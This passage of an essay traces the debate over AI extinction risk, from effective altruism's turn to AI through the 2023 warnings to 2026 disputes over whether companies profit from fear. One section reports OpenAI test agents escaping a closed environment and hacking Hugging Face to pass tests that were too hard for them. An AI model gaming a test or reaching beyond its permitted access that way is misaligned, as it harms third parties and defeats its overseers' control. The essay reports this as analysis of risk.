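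Wiblin, who had studied genetics and economics, recalled that those who worried about AI early on were mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several fields, and that computer scientists were harder to convince. He also thought that worrying about AI was a poor way to feel important, because most of the early worriers saw no path to a solution and nothing they could do themselves. Almost everyone he knew who was especially worried had first planned to work on something else, such as poverty or factory farming.

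These recollections come from people inside the movement, but the example of the 2015 critics supports them. Ng, Etzioni and most of the others who dismissed the danger were computer scientists, so studying computer science does not reliably lead people to fear AI. Matthews may have been more accurate about the conference, where much of the audience worked in technology. Such an audience could easily find a technical problem more attractive than a malaria programme, even if philosophers had discovered the problem.

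The Centre for Effective Altruism accepted part of Matthews's criticism. It agreed that the movement could be self-congratulatory and should become more diverse, and said that one of its staff worked full-time on inclusion. Matthews had also warned that too much "meta-charity", or giving to organisations that recruit more givers, produces a movement that is "really good at expanding itself" but not necessarily good at helping people.

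### Whether the poor lost anything

None of this establishes that AI research drew money away from the poor. Kaufman, who thought the people worried about AI were mistaken but sincere, was one of the few to address the question. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), he wrote that if donors to AI research had never heard of effective altruism, they would probably have spent the money on themselves, as most people do. Some did switch from Oxfam to MIRI, but he believed that far more people joined the movement and greatly increased their giving to poverty charities.

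Kaufman gave no figures. His argument is plausible for people who joined the movement because of AI, but weaker for those who joined because of poverty and then changed their minds. Wiblin had just described many such people to rebut Matthews's charge of bias. But if nearly everyone he knew who worried about AI had first meant to work on something else, then AI had drawn talent away from other causes, including poverty, which supports another of Matthews's charges.

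Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to work on existential risk, and that money did not go to poverty charities. He thought people who gave a larger or smaller share to that work also belonged in the movement. He also warned Matthews, who cared a great deal about farm animals, that critics could use his arguments against that cause by asking why anyone worries about chickens while millions of families live on the minimum wage.

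The philosopher Srinivasan repeated Matthews's report that autumn and drew a broader conclusion. She feared that the movement's calculations were too easy to use "to tell us exactly what we want to hear". This is a fair complaint when the calculation includes 10⁵² lives, because a small change in an invented exponent reverses the answer. It has some force even when the calculation includes only people alive now, since nobody knew which row of the table to believe. She wrote, less accurately, that the movement's favoured solution was more money for AI research. Its members wanted research on making AI safe, although Matthews suspected that the two kinds of research were hard to separate.

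Srinivasan would not have been satisfied if effective altruists had moved money from MIRI back to malaria nets. She called effective altruism a conservative movement that took the world's institutions as given and ignored the causes of poverty, such as debt, exploitation and the terms of international trade. MacAskill had estimated that an Oxford student's attempt to enter Parliament was worth £8 million. He multiplied the resources an average MP controls by the historical odds of success for politically ambitious students on the same course, about one in thirty. Srinivasan asked how anyone would do the same calculation for a person who wanted to overthrow capitalism. She still thought well of some of the charities, and set up a regular donation to one of them when she was halfway through MacAskill's book.

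The person who opened the Effective Altruism Forum's *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called Srinivasan's review some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the movement in some time, and noted that she had talked to MacAskill at length before publishing it. Unlike Matthews, who thought effective altruists had left a good method for a bad one, Srinivasan doubted the original method, even when the money went to bed nets.

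### Two sceptics who changed their minds

Karnofsky had spent years evaluating poverty charities and was not a computer scientist, so he does not fit Matthews's description of the people who worried about AI. When he first heard MIRI's ideas in 2007, he found them interesting but did not feel qualified to judge them. No experts endorsed them, and he assumed the experts had good counterarguments. In 2012 he published a long critique. His main technical objection was that future AI would probably work as a tool that answers questions rather than an agent that acts on its own.

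He then looked for counterarguments and found none that convinced him. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, but Russell agreed with its central point. He also found the published criticisms weak, and knew of no AI researcher who raised his own objection about tools. As he learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, he came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

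The conference in Puerto Rico convinced Karnofsky that no academic field was responsible for the question of AI risk, so he had learned very little from experts' silence about it. He did not read the conference's open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom, but he then directed some of Open Philanthropy's spending towards AI.

Karnofsky had learned mainly that other people had not thought much about the danger from AI. That is a good reason to stop treating their silence as a refutation, but it is weaker evidence that the danger is real. He acknowledged that the case was "far from" settled and that his social circle, which included a housemate who was a former member of Bostrom's institute, had played a minor part in his thinking.

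Matthews took longer to change his mind. In *How effective altruism went from a niche movement* (2022), he described the movement as "more powerful and more idiosyncratic" than the one he had met in 2013. In April 2026, he gave up his 2015 position in *The AI people have been right a lot*, writing that it was now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". He had expected computer scientists, banks and insurers to react if AI was going to matter so much, and had taken their calm as evidence that it would not, as Karnofsky once had. He had also been prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism.

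Matthews remembered meeting three people at the conference who he thought were making a bad bet with their careers. Chris Olah, then at Google, more or less founded the study of how neural networks work internally, and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, now shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a software engineer at PayPal, founded Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

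He admitted only that he had been wrong to refuse to consider that AI might become hugely important. He wrote that disagreeing with these people about its dangers was not in itself a mistake. He did not revisit the probabilities of 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁵, and the importance of a technology does not show that a donation will make it safer. He had also left journalism for Open Philanthropy, which now has another name and still funds work on AI risk. His new job does not make him wrong about how fast AI has improved, which is hard to dispute in 2026.

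In the replies to *The AI people have been right a lot* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader granted that AI had advanced as predicted, but saw no strong evidence that safety researchers had reduced the danger. He argued that AI companies want reliable products and might have done much of the same research anyway. He thought the movement might have achieved more if it had kept to malaria nets and hen welfare. Others listed institutes, outside evaluators and training programmes that effective altruists had helped to build or staff, but he was asking whether these had made anyone safer.

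Another reader objected that bed nets look much less valuable if AI kills everyone within a few years, because estimates of their benefit assume that the children go on to live full lives. This is correct, but a 5% chance of extinction reduces the nets' expected value by at most 5%. The danger from AI would be a strong reason to stop buying nets only for someone who thought extinction both likely and near.

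### Work that might defeat itself

In 2015 Matthews also wrote that it was hard to think of ways to tackle the problem "other than doing more AI research", which might make the catastrophe more likely. Carey replied that people worried about AI were also briefing politicians, bringing researchers together and forecasting the technology. Those doing technical work were trying to make safety advance faster than capability. Russell, for example, had recommended more work on machines that learn what people want, and less on refining the neural networks behind recent progress. Carey said it would be very odd if every one of these efforts increased the danger.

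That answers the claim that nothing could help, but one large mistake can outweigh many small successes. In the summer of 2026 the blogger henryaj, who had joined the movement in about 2013, argued in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that this might have happened. According to the post, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give the answers that people prefer. They meant it to make AI safer, but it also turned programs that merely continued a text into useful assistants, and so into products.

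People from the same circles were among the first to work out how predictably language models improve with size, which made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one. Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to use all ten thousand processors in a new supercomputer for a single model, though many of his colleagues were sceptical. He later left to found Anthropic.

The blogger admitted that all this might have happened without these people, and nobody can test whether it would have. One person who replied to Matthews on the forum thought it plausible that early safety work had made the race between AI companies start sooner and move faster, but he had not studied the history closely enough to say. He added that even if this was true, safety work from now on could still do good.

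## After ChatGPT: the charge that AI companies gain from talk of extinction

In 2015 most of the best-known people who warned about extinction did not run AI companies, and many of those who dismissed the danger worked in the industry. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within seven months the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a warning about extinction, while their companies raced to build more powerful systems. Critics in 2015 had mostly called such warnings mistaken, and ITIF had said they would hurt the industry, but many critics now said the warnings helped it.

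### The pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it within days, including Musk and Bengio. Bengio had worried in 2015 that claims of extreme danger would drive away investors and students.

The letter cited in support a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that such systems imitate language without understanding it and repeat the prejudices in the text they learn from. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper, had left Google in a dispute over it.

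They did not welcome the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, objected to "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute). The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published the longer answer, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on 31 March. They thought the letter ignored three harms: companies exploited workers and took other people's data, synthetic text and images were spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people trust chatbots too readily and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machine. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility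 for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people affected, such as migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' output.

Gebru and colleagues were a little unfair to the letter when they complained that it addressed none of the harms already under way, including the spread of synthetic media. The letter proposed watermarking such media, which they agreed with and had themselves proposed in 2021. The letter is also a poor example of a warning that serves AI companies, because a six-month pause would have badly hurt the leading ones. A pause might have helped Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, that month and had to catch up with OpenAI.

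### One sentence in May and an editorial in June

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter warning on 30 May. Its signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind. Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely, also signed.

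Critics noticed that the sentence committed nobody to anything. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day on the machine-learning site fast.ai, argued that if the executives believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Otherwise, it was hard to see why this danger was as pressing as the war in Ukraine or a pandemic that was not yet over.

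The challenge is serious, but an executive can fear a technology and still build it because they expect rivals to do so if one company stops. Such an executive would ask for a joint agreement, as the signatories more or less did. The executive might also be fooling themselves about how much safer the technology is in their own hands.

In June the editors of Nature joined in with an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They described stories about existential risk as fearmongering. They also wanted governments to invite a wider group to consultations such as the coming British summit, including researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of the communities most exposed to them.

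Nature had earlier defended people who gave such warnings. According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, when ITIF gave Musk and Hawking its Luddite Award in 2016, the journal attacked the think tank's "fanciful futurism" and called the two men's concerns legitimate. At the time, the people mocking the warnings were defending the industry, but by 2023 the industry's own leaders were issuing them. Nature's editors may have been equally wary of the industry both times.

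In *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, a writer who did not count himself among the "doomsters" complained that Nature's editors had dismissed the danger "pretty summarily, without engagement". Price and Connelly (2023) replied more fully in *Nature and the Machines*. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone, they suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which is roughly one in 10 million flights. Nature's editors could not have known that the danger from AI was so small.

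That is a good argument against the word "fearmongering", but it doesn't address the complaint about who gets invited to summits, which would be just as reasonable if the danger were real. Price and Connelly were also defending their own field, since Price had helped to run CSER and Connelly was its director. Like the executives, they had an interest in people taking the risk seriously, but nobody has claimed that this interest refutes what they wrote.

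### How fear could pay

Calo, who had asked with Crawford in 2016 for more research on AI's social effects, gave the clearest account of what the industry stood to gain. He knew many of the people who had signed the May statement and thought most of them were sincere, but he asked in Undark why Dr Frankenstein was "holding the pitchfork". His answer and those of other critics add up to a mechanism with three steps:

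1. Fear advertises power. A product that could end humanity must be able to do a great deal, so investors want a share of it, businesses fear being left behind, and governments fear that China will get there first.
2. Fear gives executives the floor. If the danger lies in systems that only a few companies can build, the people who run those companies look like the experts.
3. Fear moves the rules to future systems. Legislators who are thinking about superintelligence write fewer rules for the products already on sale.

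Calo thought the third step would save the companies money. Reducing bias, surveillance, job loss and energy use takes staff and resources, and he wrote that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for dismissing people who worked on privacy and ethics. He expected action to prevent extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops with philosophers, and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

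*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave a more concrete example of how rules for one danger could hinder efforts against another. A legislator who fears that an AI will escape human control has reason to stop companies from releasing their models and training data publicly. But outsiders need such releases to check the systems for faults, and smaller firms need them to compete. The restriction could therefore make the industry less transparent and more concentrated. Richards and colleagues objected to making extinction risk a global priority because governments pass only so many laws each year, but they did not want research on it to stop.

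Their example depends on a real conflict between two policies, which makes it stronger than a general complaint about attention, but it does not apply to every policy. One reader of Calo's article pointed out that if governments slowed AI development, they would also reduce the other harms he had listed.

The first step is in tension with the third, because fear strong enough to impress investors may also persuade a government to restrict the product, and companies cannot easily control which happens. Tobacco companies and carmakers have not usually promoted their products as deadly. Calo could reply that he meant a danger distant enough to make the product sound powerful without making anyone want to ban it. That reply was plausible in 2023, but it is harder to apply to warnings about the next few years.

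Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made an objection that does not depend on anybody's motives. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes her as saying that AI already threatens low-paid workers, disabled people and others with little power. She argues that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not matter. People who work on existential risk can reply that extinction would also kill everyone she named. But if she is asking why politicians listened to them within months, when people already harmed by AI had waited for years, that reply does not answer her question.

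### Gebru and Torres on the ideology behind the warnings

Gebru also criticized longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. In their 2023 statement, she and her co-authors called it "a dangerous ideology". In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a longer version of the argument, which criticized the whole effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any mental work a person can.

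Gebru and Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they coined it because the same people kept turning up in several of the movements, and listing every connection for every person was unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, helped to found longtermism, and his circle had close links to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru wanted to know how eugenic ideas had influenced both the wish to build AGI and people's expectations of what it would do.

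In this account, people who expect AGI to bring paradise and people who expect it to kill everyone share the belief that a godlike machine is coming and that whoever builds it will decide humanity's future, so both want the right people to build it. KQED discussed a similar argument from *The AI Con*, a book by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, that AI's "boosters" and those who predict doom add to the same hype.

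The critique's history is largely sound. In 2009 the AAAI panel blamed transhumanists for the sense of urgency about superintelligence, and effective altruists helped found or staff several of the companies. The critique also explains why some of the people most afraid of AI are building it, which puzzles many outsiders. The blogger henryaj, who was himself an effective altruist, gave much the same account of Amodei and Christiano.

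The critique is weaker as an argument about the danger itself, because an idea can have strange origins and still be true. Hinton's doubts in 2015 about controlling a smarter machine did not depend on trillions of future people or on improving the human race. The case for research can also be made without longtermism, by counting only people now alive. A critic who rejects all seven movements still has to decide whether Russell was right about badly specified goals.

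### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The dispute reached a far larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. According to Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Coxon wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, adding that executives often sounded calmer in the press than in private.

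Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote in support and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The next day Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this was "not unreasonable". On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking for slower development of AI, which Altman and Musk quickly endorsed.

Replies came within days, and many were about motives. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) called apocalyptic statements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and influence regulation, and repeated a report that Coxon had spent only about six weeks at Anthropic. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon on that point, noting that he had worked at OpenAI for more than two years before joining Anthropic. Marcus thought some of the people attacking Coxon were spreading lies.

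Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he thought they had no idea how the world would react. In his view, ten years of such warnings had made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. In June 2023, a month after he and Altman had both asked at a Senate hearing for an agency to govern AI, Marcus said the big companies were "not necessarily interested in the rest of us", according to TerraDaily.

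Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, called the executives' warnings a "misdirection play" that hid their reluctance to regulate themselves and delayed government oversight. He repeated fast.ai's challenge in a milder form, arguing that if Amodei believed companies had to slow down, he could begin with his own. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* put the challenge in its title. It also asked why private companies had so much power over the human future, whether or not AI would cause extinction.

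The accusation also came from the American right, which had hardly figured in the argument before. The conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway said the alarm was about "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it (LaChance 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*). She feared that the companies would use that control to censor people after Trump left office, and would "keep anybody else out for decades to come". Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, wrote that AI companies were paying for the campaign to regulate them.

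Gebru used the same phrase two weeks later, just after winning a Right Livelihood Award and two days after Trump and the heads of the main AI companies announced voluntary safety standards. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that the executives were marketing faulty products as "superpowerful, superintelligent" and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody would hold them liable under existing laws. In November she discussed the industry again on a podcast, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), whose host asked whether the whole "apocalyptic storyline" was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

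These critics agreed that the companies gained from fear, but not on what they gained:

| What the companies would gain | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Money from investors and customers | Investment or sales that rise because of the warnings |
| Less attention to harm their products already do | Less news, concern or lawmaking about that harm when extinction is in the news |
| Protection from smaller rivals | Lobbying for licences or tests that only large companies can afford |
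| Escape from existing law | Voluntary standards that take the place of lawsuits and enforcement |

The last two are almost opposites, since Hemingway thought the companies wanted regulation and Gebru thought they wanted to avoid it. Barrett saw executives' repeated calls for national and global rules as a way to put off doing anything themselves. If a request for voluntary standards is taken as an attempt to escape the law, and a request for binding rules as an attempt to shut out rivals or delay, then neither request is good evidence of a motive. The details of what companies ask for, and what they do when a legislature offers it, are better evidence.

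The voluntary standards of September fit Gebru's version fairly well, since a company worried about liability would choose them. But an administration hostile to regulation would also offer them, whatever the companies wanted.

### What the critics now call the real problems

In 2015 Ng worried about truck drivers' jobs, and in 2016 Crawford and Calo worried about the use of AI in courts and hospitals. Critics in 2026 still mentioned jobs and bias, but they had added war, fraud, faked images, students who no longer think for themselves, and AI agents that break into computers.

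Branko Marcetic described two military cases in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026). In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials read the report properly and cancelled the operation. The second case was an attack that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Staff had used Maven, a Palantir targeting system, to choose targets in a few minutes instead of hours, and had assumed that it would point out any errors in the intelligence.

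Marcetic thought the debate about superintelligence was beside the point because AI's stupidity already made it dangerous, though he did not say that people should ignore superintelligence. Achenbach had called this danger "superstupidity" in 2015, when his best example was a stock-market crash that lasted minutes. Marcetic's cases are far worse, and one of them could have led to a war between nuclear powers. Geist had feared something similar when he wrote about submarine-hunting drones.

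Marcetic also wrote that people were "so fixated" on future machines that they were forgetting the harm AI was doing now. His own sources count against this. CNN reported the story of the Chinese ship on 18 September, ten days after Coxon's announcement, and the New York Times and the Washington Post published the articles he cited on AI's damage to education that same month. Editors were evidently covering both subjects, though it would take surveys to show how much readers remembered of either.

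Weapons are an odd contrast to the warnings of 2015, because Russell and the Future of Life Institute campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons that July. AI agents are an even odder one, since both sides now cite the same incident as evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a group of agents in a closed environment. Some tests were too hard for them, so they found a way out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

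When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to this hack. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), by the science writer Philip Ball, was unimpressed by the example. Ball relied on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explained that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the system a route to the internet. OpenAI's staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been watching. Ball complained that reporters wrote of a model that had "gone rogue", as if no company were involved.

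Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, made the same complaint more sharply, arguing that companies "launder responsibility to the tools they build". Ringer gave another example from mathematics, a declaration signed by twenty-seven Fields Medal winners called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The mathematicians were objecting to companies that treated famous open problems as a way to show off and rushed out the results, though the title suggests a fault in the machines.

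Ringer and Mitchell were right about who was responsible for the hack, but the engineers' carelessness does not explain why the agents left the test environment. The agents were trying to pass a test, and breaking into another company's computers helped them do it. Russell had described this fault when he discussed badly specified goals. A company that lets this happen is negligent, and a much more capable system with the same fault would be more dangerous. These two claims are compatible, though it is convenient for OpenAI if the public hears only the second.

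### Who gained and who gave something up

Scott Alexander, who had listed the worried researchers in 2015, replied to the accusation in October. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he called every version of it "clearly false". He argued first that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

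He also listed people who had given something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Christiano left in 2021 to start a non-profit. Coxon probably gave up millions. These people could hardly have been trying to raise the value of shares they were giving away. Among the critics, Gebru similarly lost her job at Google over a paper about present harms.

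Alexander showed that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology, so he didn't invent the fear to sell Claude. Altman and Musk had also been warning about AI for years. Executives who have long held this belief can still benefit from it after founding a company.

People inside the industry have also made the distraction claim. *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and helped invent the technology behind chatbots, said in the week of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit that doomsday scenarios drew attention from immediate risks such as mass-produced misinformation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the article about regulation with Richards, was a vice-president of Google, whose AI chief, Hassabis, had signed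 the May statement. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and is still not worried. Jensen Huang, who complained about the "doomer narrative", heads a company that has probably earned more from AI than any other.

If fear were plainly good for business, these men would be passing up an easy profit. But they have interests too, since a company that lags behind the leaders, or gives its models away, may lose more from rules on powerful systems than from rules on misinformation. By the standard critics apply to Altman, Gomez's remark is as suspect as Altman's signature. The simpler explanation seems to be that most of these people say roughly what they believe, and companies then publicise whichever beliefs suit them.

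Alexander's evidence is enough to reject the claim that the industry made up the danger, which is close to what Tenbarge and some commentators on the right suggested. It is weaker against Calo, Marcus and Ball, who all accepted that many of the warnings were sincere. Ball quoted Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, as saying that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". Ball even suggested that the technology companies had come to believe their own myth. Resignations cannot refute this argument, because a sincere warning can still be good publicity.

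To support this weaker claim, a critic has to show that the warnings brought in money or held off regulation. Marcus asserted that they brought in money, and investment has grown enormously. But investors had another obvious reason to fund AI once ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The best evidence for Marcus is OpenAI, which its founders started partly because they feared what others might build. Even there, the founders and donors acted on their own beliefs, not in response to advertising.

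Price and Connelly suggested in 2023 that people assessing a risk should ignore attacks on the motives of those warning about it, unless the motives affect how far to trust the advice. By that rule, readers have reason to discount an executive's estimate of how powerful the next model will be, and even more reason to discount a promise to keep it safe. They have much less reason to discount Hinton, Kokotajlo or a survey of academics.

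Alexander retold a New Yorker story that helps both sides. In 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise the company on ethics. Hedley proposed to executives that OpenAI might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" According to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), Brockman was at the White House in September 2026 when Trump announced the industry's voluntary safety standards.

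## Does talk of extinction lower concern about present harms?

Critics say that AI companies benefit from public fear in several ways, most of which are hard to measure. Distraction is easier to measure than most. If talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI already does, the change should be visible in surveys, search records and the news. Ng, Crawford and Calo assumed this effect in 2015 and 2016, and a few researchers have looked for it since 2023. They have found little sign of it among ordinary readers, but they have hardly studied editors, legislators and funders, whose attention probably matters more.

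### How one danger could crowd out another

Richards and colleagues gave the best account of how attention to extinction might draw effort away from other problems. They argued that academics and funders, like legislators, have limited capacity. Academics can't study every danger at once, and funders pay for the problems society treats as priorities. An asteroid could kill everyone, yet governments spend little on deflecting one, because making asteroids a top priority would take resources from more pressing problems such as climate change.

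They also had two reasons to think that extinction would get more than its share of attention. People take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. And extinction is so terrible in theory that it can distort decisions even if it is very unlikely. Richards and colleagues concluded that giving priority to existential risk may weaken work on known harms, but that work on known harms does not weaken protection against extinction. For example, they suggested that scientists who have to fill in questionnaires about how their work might contribute to extinction may spend less time asking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.

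The point about cues is the strongest, because it explains how one subject could crowd out others without anyone intending it. But limited attention does not determine which subject gets less of it. Suppose a newspaper always runs 100 stories a week, four of them about AI's present harms, and then makes room for three about extinction. If the new stories replace old ones at random, coverage of present harms falls by about an eighth of a story a week on average. If one reporter writes everything about AI and can manage only four stories a week, only one will still be about present harms. If the editor decides that AI has become a big subject and assigns a second reporter to it, coverage of present harms may even grow.

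Richards and colleagues allowed for something like the last case, writing that discussing a rogue superintelligence could usefully draw the public and policymakers to AI safety, though they feared that such an emotive subject might backfire. Their claim that the competition runs only one way is harder to accept. If researchers' time is limited, nearer-term work could also have crowded out concern for the longer term, as Bostrom feared in 2015.

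### The distraction claim in premises

Most critics made the distraction claim in interviews and opinion pieces, which don't require them to list their premises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) listed the premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, drawing on the Nature editorial of June 2023, a blog post by David Thorstad, and remarks by Gebru and by Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. They did not attribute the whole argument to any of these people. Most of the seven authors are academic philosophers. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has organised several of the warnings in question. After peer review, the paper appeared in the March 2026 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*.

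Their version of the argument runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm that AI causes today.
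3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with that harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear had caused the rise. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the fear and the funding. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

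They accepted that technology executives are prominent in the debate, but pointed out that tobacco and energy executives had also dominated policy discussions. Wealth and power therefore seemed to explain this prominence better than talk of extinction did. They wrote that executives who resist regulation may well distract from present harms, but that companies in many industries resist regulation.

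They found little evidence that companies steer public discussion towards the future. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures made by its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. That July, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted the public to fear its future products would have little reason to suppress such warnings. The Google example is weaker, because a company can fix an embarrassing fault while telling legislators to worry about something else. Crawford and Calo observed in 2016 that companies fix such faults after an outcry.

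Swoboda and colleagues disputed the effect on politicians by citing laws against present harms. They also argued that all four effects, even if real, would not necessarily cause distraction, because giving attention and resources to one problem does not always take them from another. A danger as large as extinction can arise in many ways, so people who study it may notice other risks too. But Swoboda and colleagues conceded that talk of existential risk could cause "some" distraction. For example, someone worried about bias might work on removing prejudiced or abusive text from a model's training data, which someone worried about existential risk might consider ineffective.

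This reconstruction makes critics show more than they need to. Its first premise is false if any of the four effects is missing, but a critic needs only one effect that distracts people. Whittaker's complaint, that politicians listened within months to people who feared extinction, does not depend on how much anyone invested in AI. Swoboda and colleagues also left out the argument about cues. They discussed Richards and colleagues' article at length, but for a different claim, that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI.

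Swoboda and colleagues' strongest point is that the critics assumed a cause without proving it. The critics had noticed that fear, investment and executives' influence all grew after ChatGPT, and assumed that the fear caused the other two. That could still be true, and Swoboda and colleagues concluded only that the worry about distraction "may be overstated".

### Whether the two concerns help each other

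Other writers have denied that the two concerns compete. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed to reconcile them through their shared interest in AI. He thought it more useful to distinguish people who develop AI out of intellectual interest from people who develop it to benefit society.

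A year later, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that each side had a practical reason to pay attention to the other. People worried about the distant future should care about today's policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could affect how things turn out later. People worried about the present could use the other side's forecasts and plans for unlikely events.

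Price used Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, his reply to the Nature editorial, quoting their warning that people's future decisions "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". He adds that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk, so ignoring either would be like "tying one hand behind our back". In October 2023 Nature printed a short reply by Price and Connelly, titled *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

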